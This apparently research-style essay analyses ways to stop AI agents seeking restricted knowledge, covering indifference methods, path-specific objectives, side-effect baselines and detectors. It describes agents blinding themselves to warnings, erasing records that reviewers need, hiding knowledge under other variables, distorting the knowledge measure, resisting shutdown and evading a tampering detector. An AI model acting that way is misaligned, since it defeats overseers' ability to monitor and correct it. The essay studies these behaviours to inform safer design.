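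The policy counterfactual removes the distortion caused by c but leaves the instrumental value intact, so the result is only weak indifference. With the 6 unlocked bits back in the calculation, Direct scores 6.3 + 0.1c and beats Near, because the original reward, including whatever Direct unlocks, counts in full in the 90% of cases where Y is false.

Designers also need to choose the default policy carefully. Armstrong gives two standard examples, an agent that does nothing and an agent devoted entirely to learning. If the default is to do nothing, Y is never true unless someone gives the agent the restricted knowledge, and the agent just maximizes its original reward. If the default agent is devoted to learning, it may well run Direct. Y is then always true, every experiment scores c, and the real agent has no reason to prefer one over another. A workable default policy makes discoveries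 that the designers can predict, but does not make them every time.

Designers also have to choose a model of the world. Two models can make the same predictions about everything an agent will ever observe but different ones about what would have happened under another policy, so the agent's experience cannot determine which model to use.

Armstrong's remaining methods are more useful for changing a restriction than for enforcing one. Suppose a safety board might approve access to a restricted subject, and the designers want the agent to accept the board's actual decision without lobbying. A policy counterfactual would tie the agent's reward to a hypothetical decision, while Armstrong's causal counterfactual ties it to tiny random events, such as a glitch that records an approval or a refusal regardless of what the board wants. If the agent sees an approval, the glitch that causes refusals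 can't have happened, so the agent acts as if access counts toward its reward. It gains nothing by lobbying, because the board has no influence over glitches. However, an agent that considers the two glitches equally likely will prepare equally for both outcomes, even when it knows the board will almost certainly refuse.

Designers might also impose a new restriction on an agent that is already running. A plainly curious agent that knows its rewards will change next month has a reason to rush through the subject while studying it is still rewarded. Armstrong's seamless transition prevents this with a one-time compensatory reward at the changeover, equal to what the agent could expect under the old reward minus (1 − ε) times what it expects under the new one. With ε at zero, the agent behaves before the changeover as if the old reward would last forever. But it doesn't care whether the changeover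 survives, and would willingly hand everything to a subagent that keeps the old reward. A small positive ε gives it a reason to protect the changeover, but somewhat distorts its behavior beforehand. The same lack of any reason to preserve safety measures led Yudkowsky to want a positive motivation for them.

### Tracing incentives through a diagram

To remove the instrumental value of restricted knowledge, designers have to know how that knowledge affects the agent's reward. A causal influence diagram shows this using three kinds of node, one for the agent's decision, one for its goals and one for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can directly affect the second.

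*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision doesn't affect it. The lecturer also has no incentive to control the reviews of their latest paper, which have nothing to do with the test.

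*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows such an incentive over a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the agent's goal. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes the variables that meet this condition as those an agent is both able and willing to control. Such a path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the effects along it may be zero or may cancel out.

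In the running example, there are three routes to the reward:

- experiment → permitted knowledge → reward
- experiment → restricted knowledge → reward
- experiment → restricted knowledge → later experiments → reward

Weak indifference removes the direct arrow from restricted knowledge to reward, but restricted knowledge can still affect reward through later experiments. The agent therefore still chooses Direct when the restricted bits are useful enough.

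Aversion keeps the direct arrow but makes its effect negative. The test does not depend on the sign, so an averse agent, like a curious one, can have an incentive to control what it knows, though in the opposite direction. If the penalty depends on a knowledge measure, that measure is also on the route, and the agent can have an incentive to control it too. The best reason to prefer indifference is that a penalty gives the agent a stake in its own knowledge and in how people measure it, and raising λ increases that stake.

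### Leaving one route out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose scoring an agent only on the effects it has through approved causal paths. They designed the method for "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. Their examples include people's political beliefs and market prices. They also mention roles in which people are supposed to ignore certain consequences, such as judges applying the law as it stands without regard to politics.

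Restricted knowledge often fits the description, because designers rarely know v and an agent that deliberately pursues the knowledge can use it to do harm. An analyst in a blinded drug trial has a role much like the judge's.

A path-specific objective compares each action with a default action. It counts the effects of the real action everywhere except in the delicate part of the world, which it treats as if the agent had taken the default. If a is the action under consideration, ā the default and Z the agent's restricted knowledge, the score is, up to a constant,

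$$\text{score}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the restricted knowledge the agent would have had after taking the default action.

Let the default be Safe, which reveals nothing restricted. To score Direct, the designers count its 1 permitted bit and hold the agent's restricted knowledge at zero. An agent without that knowledge can't use it in later experiments, so the 6 unlocked bits drop out and Direct scores 1. Near scores 6 by the same reasoning. Here is how that compares with the earlier methods when the 6 bits are available:

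| Experiment | Weak indifference | Effective disbelief, c = 0 | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Near | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Direct | 7 | 0 | 1 |

This also avoids the division by zero that undermined compensation. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain the difference using shutdown commands. Under utility indifference, Armstrong's original method, an agent plans on the assumption that the command doesn't arrive, and the guarantee requires every command to have some chance of arriving. A later method, causal indifference, sets the command by intervention and evaluates how the agent would do in each case, whether or not the command would ever have arrived by itself. In the same way, designers can set restricted knowledge to zero in a model of Direct even though Direct always reveals it. Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference is a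 special case of a path-specific objective.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the baseline. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy. If designers can't do that, they can write a rule for how the state usually changes. If they expect it to change very little, they can freeze it at its present value. For restricted knowledge, this means scoring every plan as if the agent will never know more about the subject than it does now.

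Whichever baseline is chosen, it must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the incentive returns. It should not depend on the agent's current policy either. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a 2016 post that formalized an idea of the researcher Chris Olah, shows how such dependence can cause strange behavior. In one of its toy games, an AI can either shut down or make 10 paperclips, which causes someone to press its shutdown button. The AI treats the button as beyond its influence but predicts the button's state from its own behavior. If it expects to make paperclips, it expects the button to be pressed and would do better to shut down. If it expects to shut down, it expects the button not to be pressed and would do better to make paperclips. The only consistent solution is to choose between the two at random.

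The diagrams describe an agent that makes a single decision, as a commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* noted, but a research agent makes many. Farquhar and colleagues address this by assuming a policy for the agent's later actions, which turns each decision into a separate problem.

### Having no incentive and holding back

Farquhar and colleagues stress that an agent with no incentive to affect something is different from an agent that tries not to affect it. For example, a judge who ignores politics does not try to keep a ruling from having political effects, and those effects may be enormous.

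A fourth experiment added to the example could yield 6.5 permitted bits and be certain to reveal the 8 restricted bits as well. Under a path-specific objective it scores 6.5, so the agent prefers it to Near. The agent accepts 7.2 more restricted bits on average to gain half a permitted bit, because restricted bits have no weight in the objective. With v at zero, an averse agent would decline this trade at any penalty rate above about 0.07.

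This matters most where good science and restricted knowledge tend to occur together. Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* criticizes the diagram approach with the example of an AI that selects content to attract clicks and can shape its users' opinions in the process. Farquhar and colleagues accept the general point that an agent may systematically influence something correlated with its goal even when it has no incentive to. If the most productive experiments in a field also reveal the most restricted knowledge, an indifferent agent will keep making restricted discoveries without seeking them. Whether that is acceptable depends on stability. A part of the world is stable if actions not aimed at it do it little harm.

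Indifference also gives the agent no reason to help. Carey and Everitt note that a causally indifferent agent will not try to influence the shutdown command, but has no incentive to give people the information they need to issue the right one. Likewise, an agent indifferent to restricted knowledge has no motive to conceal or report a discovery. Designers who want reports have to reward them separately and ensure that the reward doesn't make discoveries attractive.

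### Can designers calculate the score?

To score Direct under a path-specific objective, designers need to know what the agent would achieve after running Direct if it knew only what it would have known after running Safe, a situation that never occurs. Experiments can show this for effects within a single time step, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't for effects across multiple time steps.

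The difficulty arises when something contributes through both an approved route and an excluded one. Suppose Near's permitted results are valuable in themselves but also help the agent later infer a restricted fact, which then speeds up permitted research. The score should include the results' direct contribution but exclude their contribution through the restricted fact. Calculating it requires the agent to have the results on one route and lack them on the other, which is impossible in a real trial.

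Designers can calculate the score in a simulation, where they control the source of every effect and can replay the same events under a different action. Farquhar and colleagues did this for a simulated content recommender, and the calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Outside a simulation, extra assumptions may at least let designers put bounds on the score. With a software agent, unlike a person, they can also run a second copy and withhold the restricted results from it. But the copy may still infer what they withheld, and knowledge that training has already spread through a model's parameters is much harder to remove.

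More importantly, the incentive to seek restricted knowledge for its uses disappears even when the estimate is wrong, because all the approximations that Farquhar and colleagues propose break the route from the agent's action to the delicate state. Suppose designers wrongly assume that the agent would have learned the 8 restricted bits anyway. Every experiment then gains the same 6 unlocked bits, so Safe scores 9, Near 12 and Direct 7, and Near still leads Direct by 5. If the restricted knowledge would have helped some permitted experiments more than others, the error could lead the agent to pick a less productive one, but that is usually a smaller problem than a penalty rate set too low.

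Some training methods avoid the need to estimate what would have happened otherwise. *MONA* (2025) describes agents that optimize only the immediate result of each action plus an approval score, which replaces the agent's own planning ahead. It proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the next state and the rewards for that step, but not over later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. In the running example, the unlocked bits arrive in later experiments, so a short-sighted agent that counts restricted bits as zero would score Direct at 1 and Near at 6.

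The drawback is that the agent also ignores the later benefits of permitted knowledge, unless the approval score reflects them. If an overseer approves of Direct because of what it would unlock, the approval reintroduces that instrumental value.

None of these methods works unless the designers draw the diagram correctly. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the main practical difficulties, because it is often unclear how to divide the world into separate variables. Knowledge is especially hard to divide, as Yudkowsky's example of an AI that must not know what is in one basement suggests. If a restricted result changes the agent's notes on a permitted subject, and the designers have labeled those notes as permitted knowledge, the result still affects the reward. Mislabeling is a problem even for a fully indifferent agent, because the agent is still rewarded for permitted bits. If the 8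 restricted bits in Direct were labeled as permitted, Direct would score 9.

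## Does a penalty lead an agent to blind itself?

An agent that cares only about outcomes has no reason to turn down free information, because it can always ignore what it learns. But restricted information lowers an averse agent's score when it arrives, so that agent may do better by declining to look, blocking the source or erasing the record.

### Why free information normally can't hurt

The statistician I. J. Good is usually credited with proving, in a three-page note of 1967, that free information never lowers expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Others had the idea earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and describes an unpublished proof by Frank Ramsey that came to light in a Cambridge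 archive in 1986.

The proof is short. Suppose an agent has to choose among acts $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ and can first make a free observation with possible results $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ If it acts without looking, it has to pick one act to cover every result, and the best it can expect is

$$\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

where $P(E_k)$ is the probability of a result and $EU(A_j \mid E_k)$ is the expected utility of an act given that result. If the agent looks first, it can pick the best act for each result separately, and it expects

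$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

Looking can't lower the total, because the agent can still take the act it would have picked without looking, whatever the result. Looking raises the total unless the same act is best for every result.

Suppose the robot with the unlabeled vial scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The vial is equally likely to hold compound A or compound B, so the robot expects to score 0.5 if it labels the vial at once. If it first runs a test that is right 90% of the time, it expects 0.9. A worthless test would leave it at 0.5. Any single test might mislead the robot, but running one can't lower its expected score.

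Good applied the same reasoning to evidence an agent already has, treating consulting its own records as another free observation. An ordinary agent therefore has no more reason to erase a record than to skip a free experiment.

### When knowing has a price

The proof assumes that learning a result doesn't change what an act is worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the suspense, and the reader would then switch to the biography and enjoy it less than the unspoiled novel. Learning who the villain is spoils the novel, whoever it turns out to be. An averse agent waiting for the result of Near is in much the same position, because a restricted result carries a penalty of 8λ whatever it shows.

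Economists have studied people who avoid information for similar reasons. In *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, Golman and Loewenstein (2014) built a model in which a person's utility depends on beliefs and attention as well as material outcomes. People in the model are curious, but they also want to avoid questions they dislike thinking about, and sometimes that desire is stronger than their curiosity. This would explain why some patients decline a free medical test that could guide their treatment, even when they are already giving blood and only have to check a box. The parallel with averse agents is loose because these patients don't want to dwell on a bad outcome, whereas an averse agent avoids a restricted answer even if the news is good.

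An agent can also have reason to avoid information because of how other people respond to what it knows. Pozzi, Malings and Minca, in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, studied a manager who must repair a structure once its estimated probability of failure passes a legal limit. In one example, a failure costs her three times as much as a repair. Without the limit, she would repair only if the probability were above one in three, but the law requires a repair above one in ten.

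Suppose she puts the probability at 8%. An inspection has a 60% chance of showing that the structure is sound and a 40% chance of raising her estimate to 20%. If she skips the inspection, she expects to lose 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 of the repair cost. If she inspects, she has a 40% chance of having to pay for the repair, so she expects to lose 0.4 of that cost. The inspection is free, but it leaves her worse off by 0.16 of the repair cost. She would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid the inspection that Pozzi and colleagues modeled. They also mention an environmental cleanup project that limited its field sampling to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that had predicted success.

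Their remedy replaces the rule with charges and subsidies that make the manager's loss a concave function of her belief. A concave curve never falls below a straight line joining two of its points, so her average loss after an observation can't exceed her loss before it. A charge proportional to the probability of failure meets this condition, because its average stays the same however much she learns.

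A penalty on knowledge curves the other way. If the contents of the vial were restricted knowledge, the robot would receive no penalty while it considered the two compounds equally likely, and the penalty would rise to λ as it became certain of either one. Any informative test would then increase its penalty on average, for any positive λ. Designers could avoid this problem by penalizing the harm that restricted knowledge leads to instead of the knowledge itself, but they would need to specify and detect that harm.

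### What a delusion box would do for an averse agent

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would consistently use the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. If it would otherwise expect half the maximum, it does this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent with a goal to reach fakes the observations that would show success. An agent that seeks to predict its observations feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict, which cuts it off from the world.

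The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It learns nothing from a sequence it wrote itself, and it can't learn about anything outside while that sequence is playing. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a rigorous proof.

The argument relies on the agent valuing knowledge of every part of its environment. An agent penalized for knowledge of one part doesn't meet this condition. Ring and Orseau describe the prediction seeker as in many ways the opposite of the knowledge seeker, because it does best when nothing surprises it. An averse agent is a knowledge seeker on permitted subjects, but its incentives on restricted ones are close to those of a prediction seeker. Given a delusion box, it would do best to let the permitted signals through and replace the restricted ones with a constant. Ring and Orseau didn't analyze such an agent, but the incentive follows from how the penalty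 changes the score.

A common remedy for delusion boxes does not stop an averse agent from blinding itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's utility over its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. An agent that is supposed to warm a room then gains nothing by faking the thermometer reading, because its model still has the room cold. But an averse agent that blocks a restricted signal really does know less, so its higher score is accurate. Corrupting the knowledge measure is different, because it lowers the recorded figure while the agent still has the knowledge.

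### Switching off the channel

Suppose the restricted knowledge in Near can arrive only through one channel of an instrument, and the agent can switch this channel off but loses 1 permitted bit by doing so. With the channel off, Near scores 5 at any penalty rate, because it can't reveal anything restricted. With the channel on, it scores 6 − 0.8λ, which is less than 5 when λ exceeds 1.25.

| Experiment | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
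|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Near | 6 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Near, channel off | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct | 1 | −7 | −15 | −31 |

The indifferent agent never switches the channel off, because it would lose a permitted bit and gain nothing. The penalty rate at which the averse agent switches it off depends on how much the agent loses by doing so. If it lost nothing, any positive penalty rate would be enough.

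When restricted bits have an extra value v, the averse agent switches the channel off once the penalty rate λ exceeds v by more than 1.25. With v at 0.75, it does so at rates above 2. Before the agent could switch the channel off, it ran Near at any rate from 0.06 to 4.5. It now runs Near with the channel on only at rates from 0.06 to 2.

A weakly indifferent agent can also have a reason to switch the channel off if reviewers would stop the project after a restricted discovery. Near carries a 10% chance of such a discovery, so the agent gains by switching the channel off if it values the rest of the project at more than 10 permitted bits. An agent with a path-specific objective leaves the channel on, because it doesn't count losses that reach it through its restricted knowledge.

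Designers may be happy with an agent that blinds itself. It keeps 5 of the 6 permitted bits and removes the risk of a restricted discovery. At high penalty rates, the alternative was to fall back on Safe and keep only 3. Scientists also blind themselves deliberately, as in drug trials. And if the agent looks for channels to close, its designers don't have to find them all themselves.

The problem is that the agent decides which channels to close by how they affect its own score. Suppose the same channel would also warn of a toxic leak, which has a 1% chance of happening during Near, and the warning would prevent damage equivalent to 100 permitted bits. An agent that counts this damage expects to lose one more bit by closing the channel, so it leaves the channel open until λ exceeds 2.5. If the designers left the damage out of the agent's reward, it closes the channel once λ exceeds 1.25,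 as before.

Sometimes the restricted knowledge is also a safety warning. If knowledge about dangerous pathogens is restricted, an averse agent has a reason to avoid evidence that a sample contains one, even though the people handling the sample need to know. Drug trials often deal with a similar conflict by giving the unblinded results to an independent committee, which can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed. This works because someone planned for the warnings before blinding the analysts. An averse agent has no reason to make such a plan unless its reward accounts for the welfare of the people the plan would protect.

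### Blocking and erasing

Designers can penalize an agent once, when it learns restricted knowledge (an acquisition penalty), or for as long as it has that knowledge (a possession penalty). An acquisition penalty gives the agent a reason to block restricted information. A possession penalty also gives it a reason to erase whatever it learns anyway.

Suppose the possession penalty is 0.1 per restricted bit per step, with 20 steps left in the project. If Near reveals its 8 restricted bits and the agent keeps them, the penalty is 0.8 per step, or 16 in total. The chance of this is 10%, so the expected penalty is 1.6 and Near's expected score is 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. The agent therefore prefers to switch the channel off and score 5. An acquisition penalty of 2 per restricted bit gives the same figures.

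Now suppose the agent can erase the discovery after one step, but only by also erasing 2 permitted bits. Under the possession penalty, the loss from a discovery falls from 16 to 2.8, which raises Near to 5.72. The agent leaves the channel on, reads everything, and deletes what it would be penalized for keeping. Under the acquisition penalty, deleting the discovery doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent still closes the channel.

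This resembles a general result in economics. Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026), in *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, modeled people who care about what they believe and can partly choose it. One self learns the truth and picks a belief, and a later self acts on that belief. More information, however painful, never makes the person worse off if the choice is completely free, but it often can if the choice is limited.

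One type of person in the model can reinterpret ambiguous evidence but can't believe something the evidence has ruled out. More inconclusive evidence never hurts this person, but proof can. By analogy, an agent that can delete partial clues but not a conclusive answer might accept the clues but avoid the answer.

The advantage of erasing over blocking is that the agent sees the result first and can act on any warning it contains. But the agent also holds the restricted knowledge for at least one step, and could use it or pass it on. If the agent is never supposed to have the knowledge, a possession penalty with easy erasure fails.

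The choice between the two definitions of information gain also affects whether the robot has a reason to forget. Suppose the contents of the vial are restricted, and the robot goes from even odds to 90% certainty, then erases the test result and returns to even odds. If the penalty uses the drop in entropy, learning lowers the robot's reward by 0.53λ and forgetting raises it by the same amount, so designers who meant to penalize only acquisition would have given the robot a reason to erase the result. If the penalty uses the KL divergence and covers every change of belief, learning lowers the reward by 0.53λ and forgetting lowers it by another 0.74λ, so the robot has a reason to keep the result.

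### Interference and offsetting

Researchers have seen similar behavior in agents penalized for side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. The penalty is usually proportional to the difference between the world's current state and a baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested how the choice of baseline affects what agents do.

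The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It gives the agent a reason to prevent irreversible changes even when it would not cause them, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Changes that would have happened anyway no longer count, but the agent may collect its reward and then undo its own work to get back to the baseline, which is called offsetting.

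Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to test for each. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who will eat it at the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and can then leave it alone or put it back.

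They trained a simple reinforcement learner for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure of change, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 means ideal behavior and 0 means the agent interfered or offset. These are the results for one version of relative reachability, a measure of how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world:

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
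|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 (removes the sushi) | Performs well |
| Inaction | Near 1 | 0 (puts the vase back) |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Performs well |

With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty coefficients between 0.1 and 300 and reported the best results, so poor tuning doesn't explain the failures. The successes are therefore best cases, and the agent also had a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. Some versions of the penalty avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. They ignored reversible changes, so the agent incurred no penalty for taking the vase off the belt and had nothing to offset.

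The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced and Krakovna and colleagues modified, compares the world with what it would be if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The penalty for each change applies once, at the same time as the reward for it, and undoing the change later does not cancel the penalty. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues project both situations forward, assuming the agent does nothing more. An agent that puts a vase on the belt is therefore penalized immediately for the later breakage.

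The same incentives apply to knowledge, although these experiments didn't involve it. Suppose a colleague is about to email the agent a restricted fact. If designers set the penalty by comparing what the agent knows with what it knew at the start, the agent has a reason to block the email, or even to stop the colleague from finding the fact. If they compare it with what the agent would have known by doing nothing, the email adds no penalty because it would have come anyway. But the agent then has a reason to run Near, collect the permitted bits and erase any restricted discovery.

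A stepwise baseline removes both of these incentives and acts as an acquisition penalty. The agent incurs the penalty for Near's expected restricted bits when it chooses the experiment, and erasing them later doesn't reduce it. The agent still has a reason to switch the channel off in advance, because Near then carries no penalty. An allowance for some restricted knowledge could weaken that reason.

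Another grid world showed why the penalty should depend on how much restricted knowledge the agent acquires. The agent had to push a box out of its way, and one of the measures depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline. Pushing the box in any direction made that impossible, so every route received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short one, which left the box stuck in a corner. A fixed penalty for having any restricted knowledge would have the same fault, because an agent that had learned one bit could learn the rest without further penalty.

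### When an agent ought to undo its work

The stepwise baseline removes offsetting even where people would want it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. A stepwise baseline with forward projection penalizes the agent for the risk to the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward does not reduce that penalty.

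A research agent has the same problem after it starts Near. Its penalty already covers the restricted bits it expects to learn, so it gains nothing by sealing a restricted result before reading it, though its designers would probably want it to. A penalty based on what the agent actually learns would restore the incentive to seal such results, but also the incentive to close channels that carry warnings.

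Lindner and colleagues suggest that undoing an effect is desirable when the effect was only a means to the task, like the open door, and undesirable when it was the purpose of the task, like the rescued vase. They discuss a later proposal by Krakovna and others to let the agent undo any effect but keep rewarding it while its task stays done. A reward large enough to protect the finished task might also lead the agent to accept harmful side effects, and would give it a reason to resist being shut down. Some tasks also have no clear end. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered the problem unsolved.

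Their distinction helps with some cases of erasure. Suppose an agent sequences a bacterium to find out which antibiotics it resists, and the full genome is restricted. The agent should delete the leftover genome and keep the finding about antibiotics. The log showing that the agent once had the genome is a harder case. Producing the log was not the purpose of the task, so by this test the agent may delete it, but reviewers would need it to find out what the agent had learned.

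## Can the penalty be measured without distortion?

An agent can keep restricted knowledge and distort the knowledge measure, instead of blocking or erasing the knowledge. Both designs are vulnerable because both need the measure. It sets the averse agent's penalty, and the designers of an indifferent agent use it to identify which bits to leave out of the curiosity reward.

### Recognizing restricted knowledge

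Someone has to specify the restricted knowledge before it can be measured, and anything left out won't be counted. This is easy in a blinded drug trial, where the restricted knowledge is one list of names. With dangerous pathogens, nobody can list every relevant fact, and a complete list would itself be the sort of information the designers want to contain.

Knowledge is also hard to define. Flint (2021) examined several definitions in *The accumulation of knowledge* and found none sufficient. One was mutual information, which is how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. A sealed vial carries complete information about its own contents, but it doesn't know anything. An agent holding an encrypted file of restricted results is somewhere between knowing and not knowing them, and a measure has to assign a number to that state.

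The simplest measure is a quiz, but an agent can know more than its answers show. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) argues that language models that appear to have forgotten something have often only stopped producing it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates a more general result by Lang and colleagues that if evaluators see only part of what an agent does, the agent can raise the score they observe without doing better on the true objective.

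Restricted knowledge may also be spread over several harmless observations. Suppose the robot has two unlabeled vials, each equally likely to hold compound A or compound B, and the restricted fact is whether they match. Identifying either vial alone reveals nothing about this fact, but identifying both reveals it completely, which is 1 bit of restricted information. A measure that scores each result separately records zero restricted bits. A commenter on *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* saw some consolation in cases like this. If designers remove the dangerous facts they can trace to particular training data, the model may have to work out the rest by explicit reasoning, which people could find easier to monitor.

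### The basement

In Yudkowsky's basement example, an AI has to predict everything in the world except what is in one basement. But the basement affects things outside it, so the AI can learn about its contents without looking inside. Suppose the AI starts at even odds that the basement contains a freezer, and the household's daily electricity reading is high 90% of the time with a freezer and 10% of the time without one. One high reading brings the AI to 90% certainty that there is a freezer. A second brings it to almost 99%, a total gain of 0.9 bits of information out of a possible 1.

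If designers forbid the AI to keep a variable called "freezer in the basement", it might store the same information under another name, such as "type of household". After two high readings, the correct forecast is an 89% chance of another the next day, but an AI stuck at even odds about the freezer would forecast 50%. To predict well, it needs some quantity that takes one value when there is a freezer and another when there isn't. Yudkowsky expected many simple solutions to end this way, with something that is not technically a model of the basement but plays the same role. A reward for accurate prediction is enough to cause this, even if the AI isn't trying to evade anyone.

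His other example is a mathematician who must never know or care whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which shows that it is divisible by 9, so the mathematician would have to avoid a standard arithmetic check whenever that number came up. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) would also reveal the answer.

### What an agent gains from a wrong count

With permitted bits scoring 1 as before, the agent's score for one restricted bit depends on what the measure does with it:

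| The measure | Averse agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| counts the bit as restricted | −λ | 0 |
| misses the bit | 0 | 0 |
| counts the bit as permitted | 1 | 1 |

If the measure fails to count a restricted bit, the averse agent gains λ and the indifferent agent gains nothing. If the measure counts the bit as permitted, the averse agent gains 1 + λ and the indifferent agent gains 1.

Which of these errors an agent can exploit depends partly on how the measure scores bits it can't classify. A blacklist counts every bit as permitted unless it is identified as restricted, so the agent earns 1 for any restricted bit the measure misses. If the measure uses a whitelist instead, the agent earns a reward only for bits identified as permitted. An indifferent agent then has no reason to hide restricted knowledge, though it still gains by passing it off as permitted. But a whitelist also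 gives no reward for legitimate discoveries that nobody anticipated, which may be what the designers built a curious agent to find.

The per-bit figures overstate the difference between the designs when an agent plans ahead, because an averse agent can avoid the penalty honestly by choosing another experiment. Suppose an agent can distort the measure so that it counts every restricted bit as permitted, but must give up k permitted bits to do so. Direct then scores 9 − k under either design. The indifferent agent's best honest option is Near, which scores 6, so it distorts the measure if k is below 3. With a penalty rate of 1, the averse agent's best honest option scores 5.2, so it distorts the measure if k is below 3.8. At a rate of 4, its best honest option is Safe, and it distorts the measure if k is below 6. If it can also switch off the restricted channel and score 5 honestly, that limit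 drops to 4.

The gap is much wider after Near has produced a restricted result but before that result is measured. Having those 8 bits counted as permitted is worth 8 to the indifferent agent, 16 to an averse agent with a rate of 1, and 40 to one with a rate of 4.

Indifference weakens the agent's motive to distort the measure but does not remove it. The motive disappears if the agent cannot influence the measure. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues could also remove the motive, by treating the measure as delicate state.

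### Training a second network to look for restricted knowledge

Designers could look for restricted knowledge in an agent's internal representations instead of quizzing it. *Censoring out-of-domain representations* proposes attaching a second network, an adversary, that tries to extract off-limits information from the first network's internal states. Training then adjusts the first network so that the adversary fails. To preserve performance on permitted tasks, training erases only information that goes beyond a simple model the designers already consider safe. For example, an AI doing chemistry in a closed box could keep a crude picture of the world outside.

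This would help with the basement. An adversary trained on houses whose basements are known could find the freezer variable whatever name the AI gave it, but it would find only freezers. The main objection in the replies is that the adversary needs a very specific definition of what is off limits. Without one, training will settle on the best solution that this adversary doesn't catch, which is the nearest unblocked strategy again. One reply accepts this and says there seems to be no good way to censor everything outside a domain, as opposed to particular things that can be defined. Another warns that the method isn't robust to extremely capable systems, because it makes learning about the outside world less attractive without ruling it out.

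A comment on *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* raises a further difficulty. The test works only if the adversary doesn't already know the restricted facts, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it extracted them or supplied them itself. For a drug trial, designers can get around this by shuffling the list of who took the drug, repeating the training, and seeing whether the adversary beats chance. They can't do the same with a fact of nature, such as whether a reaction works, because it is the same in every run. They could instead give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn the fact, but then the first network may find it easy to hide what it knows. The adversary therefore seems a reasonable measure for arbitrary secrets but a poor one for scientific knowledge, which is usually what designers want to restrict.

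### When the penalty depends on a detector

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest experimental test of a detector under this kind of pressure, though the tampering is with reward rather than with a measure of knowledge. In a simulated 3D room, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. The distance between two physical blocks in the room encodes the reward the agent receives, so an agent that moves a block changes its own reward. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed reward ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

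They also trained a neural network to detect tampering. It missed none of the episodes with tampering when tested on an agent it had not seen before. They then subtracted a penalty proportional to the detector's estimate, and ended the episode when the estimate passed 50%.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the agent's reach | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with the detector penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
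| Reward out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| The same, with the detector penalty | 2% | 14.4 |

The difference between 78% and 84% means little, because ordinary agents varied by about 20 points from one training run to another. More importantly, the detector had looked excellent before an agent trained against it, but that agent then tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. The same penalty worked when the reward was out of reach.

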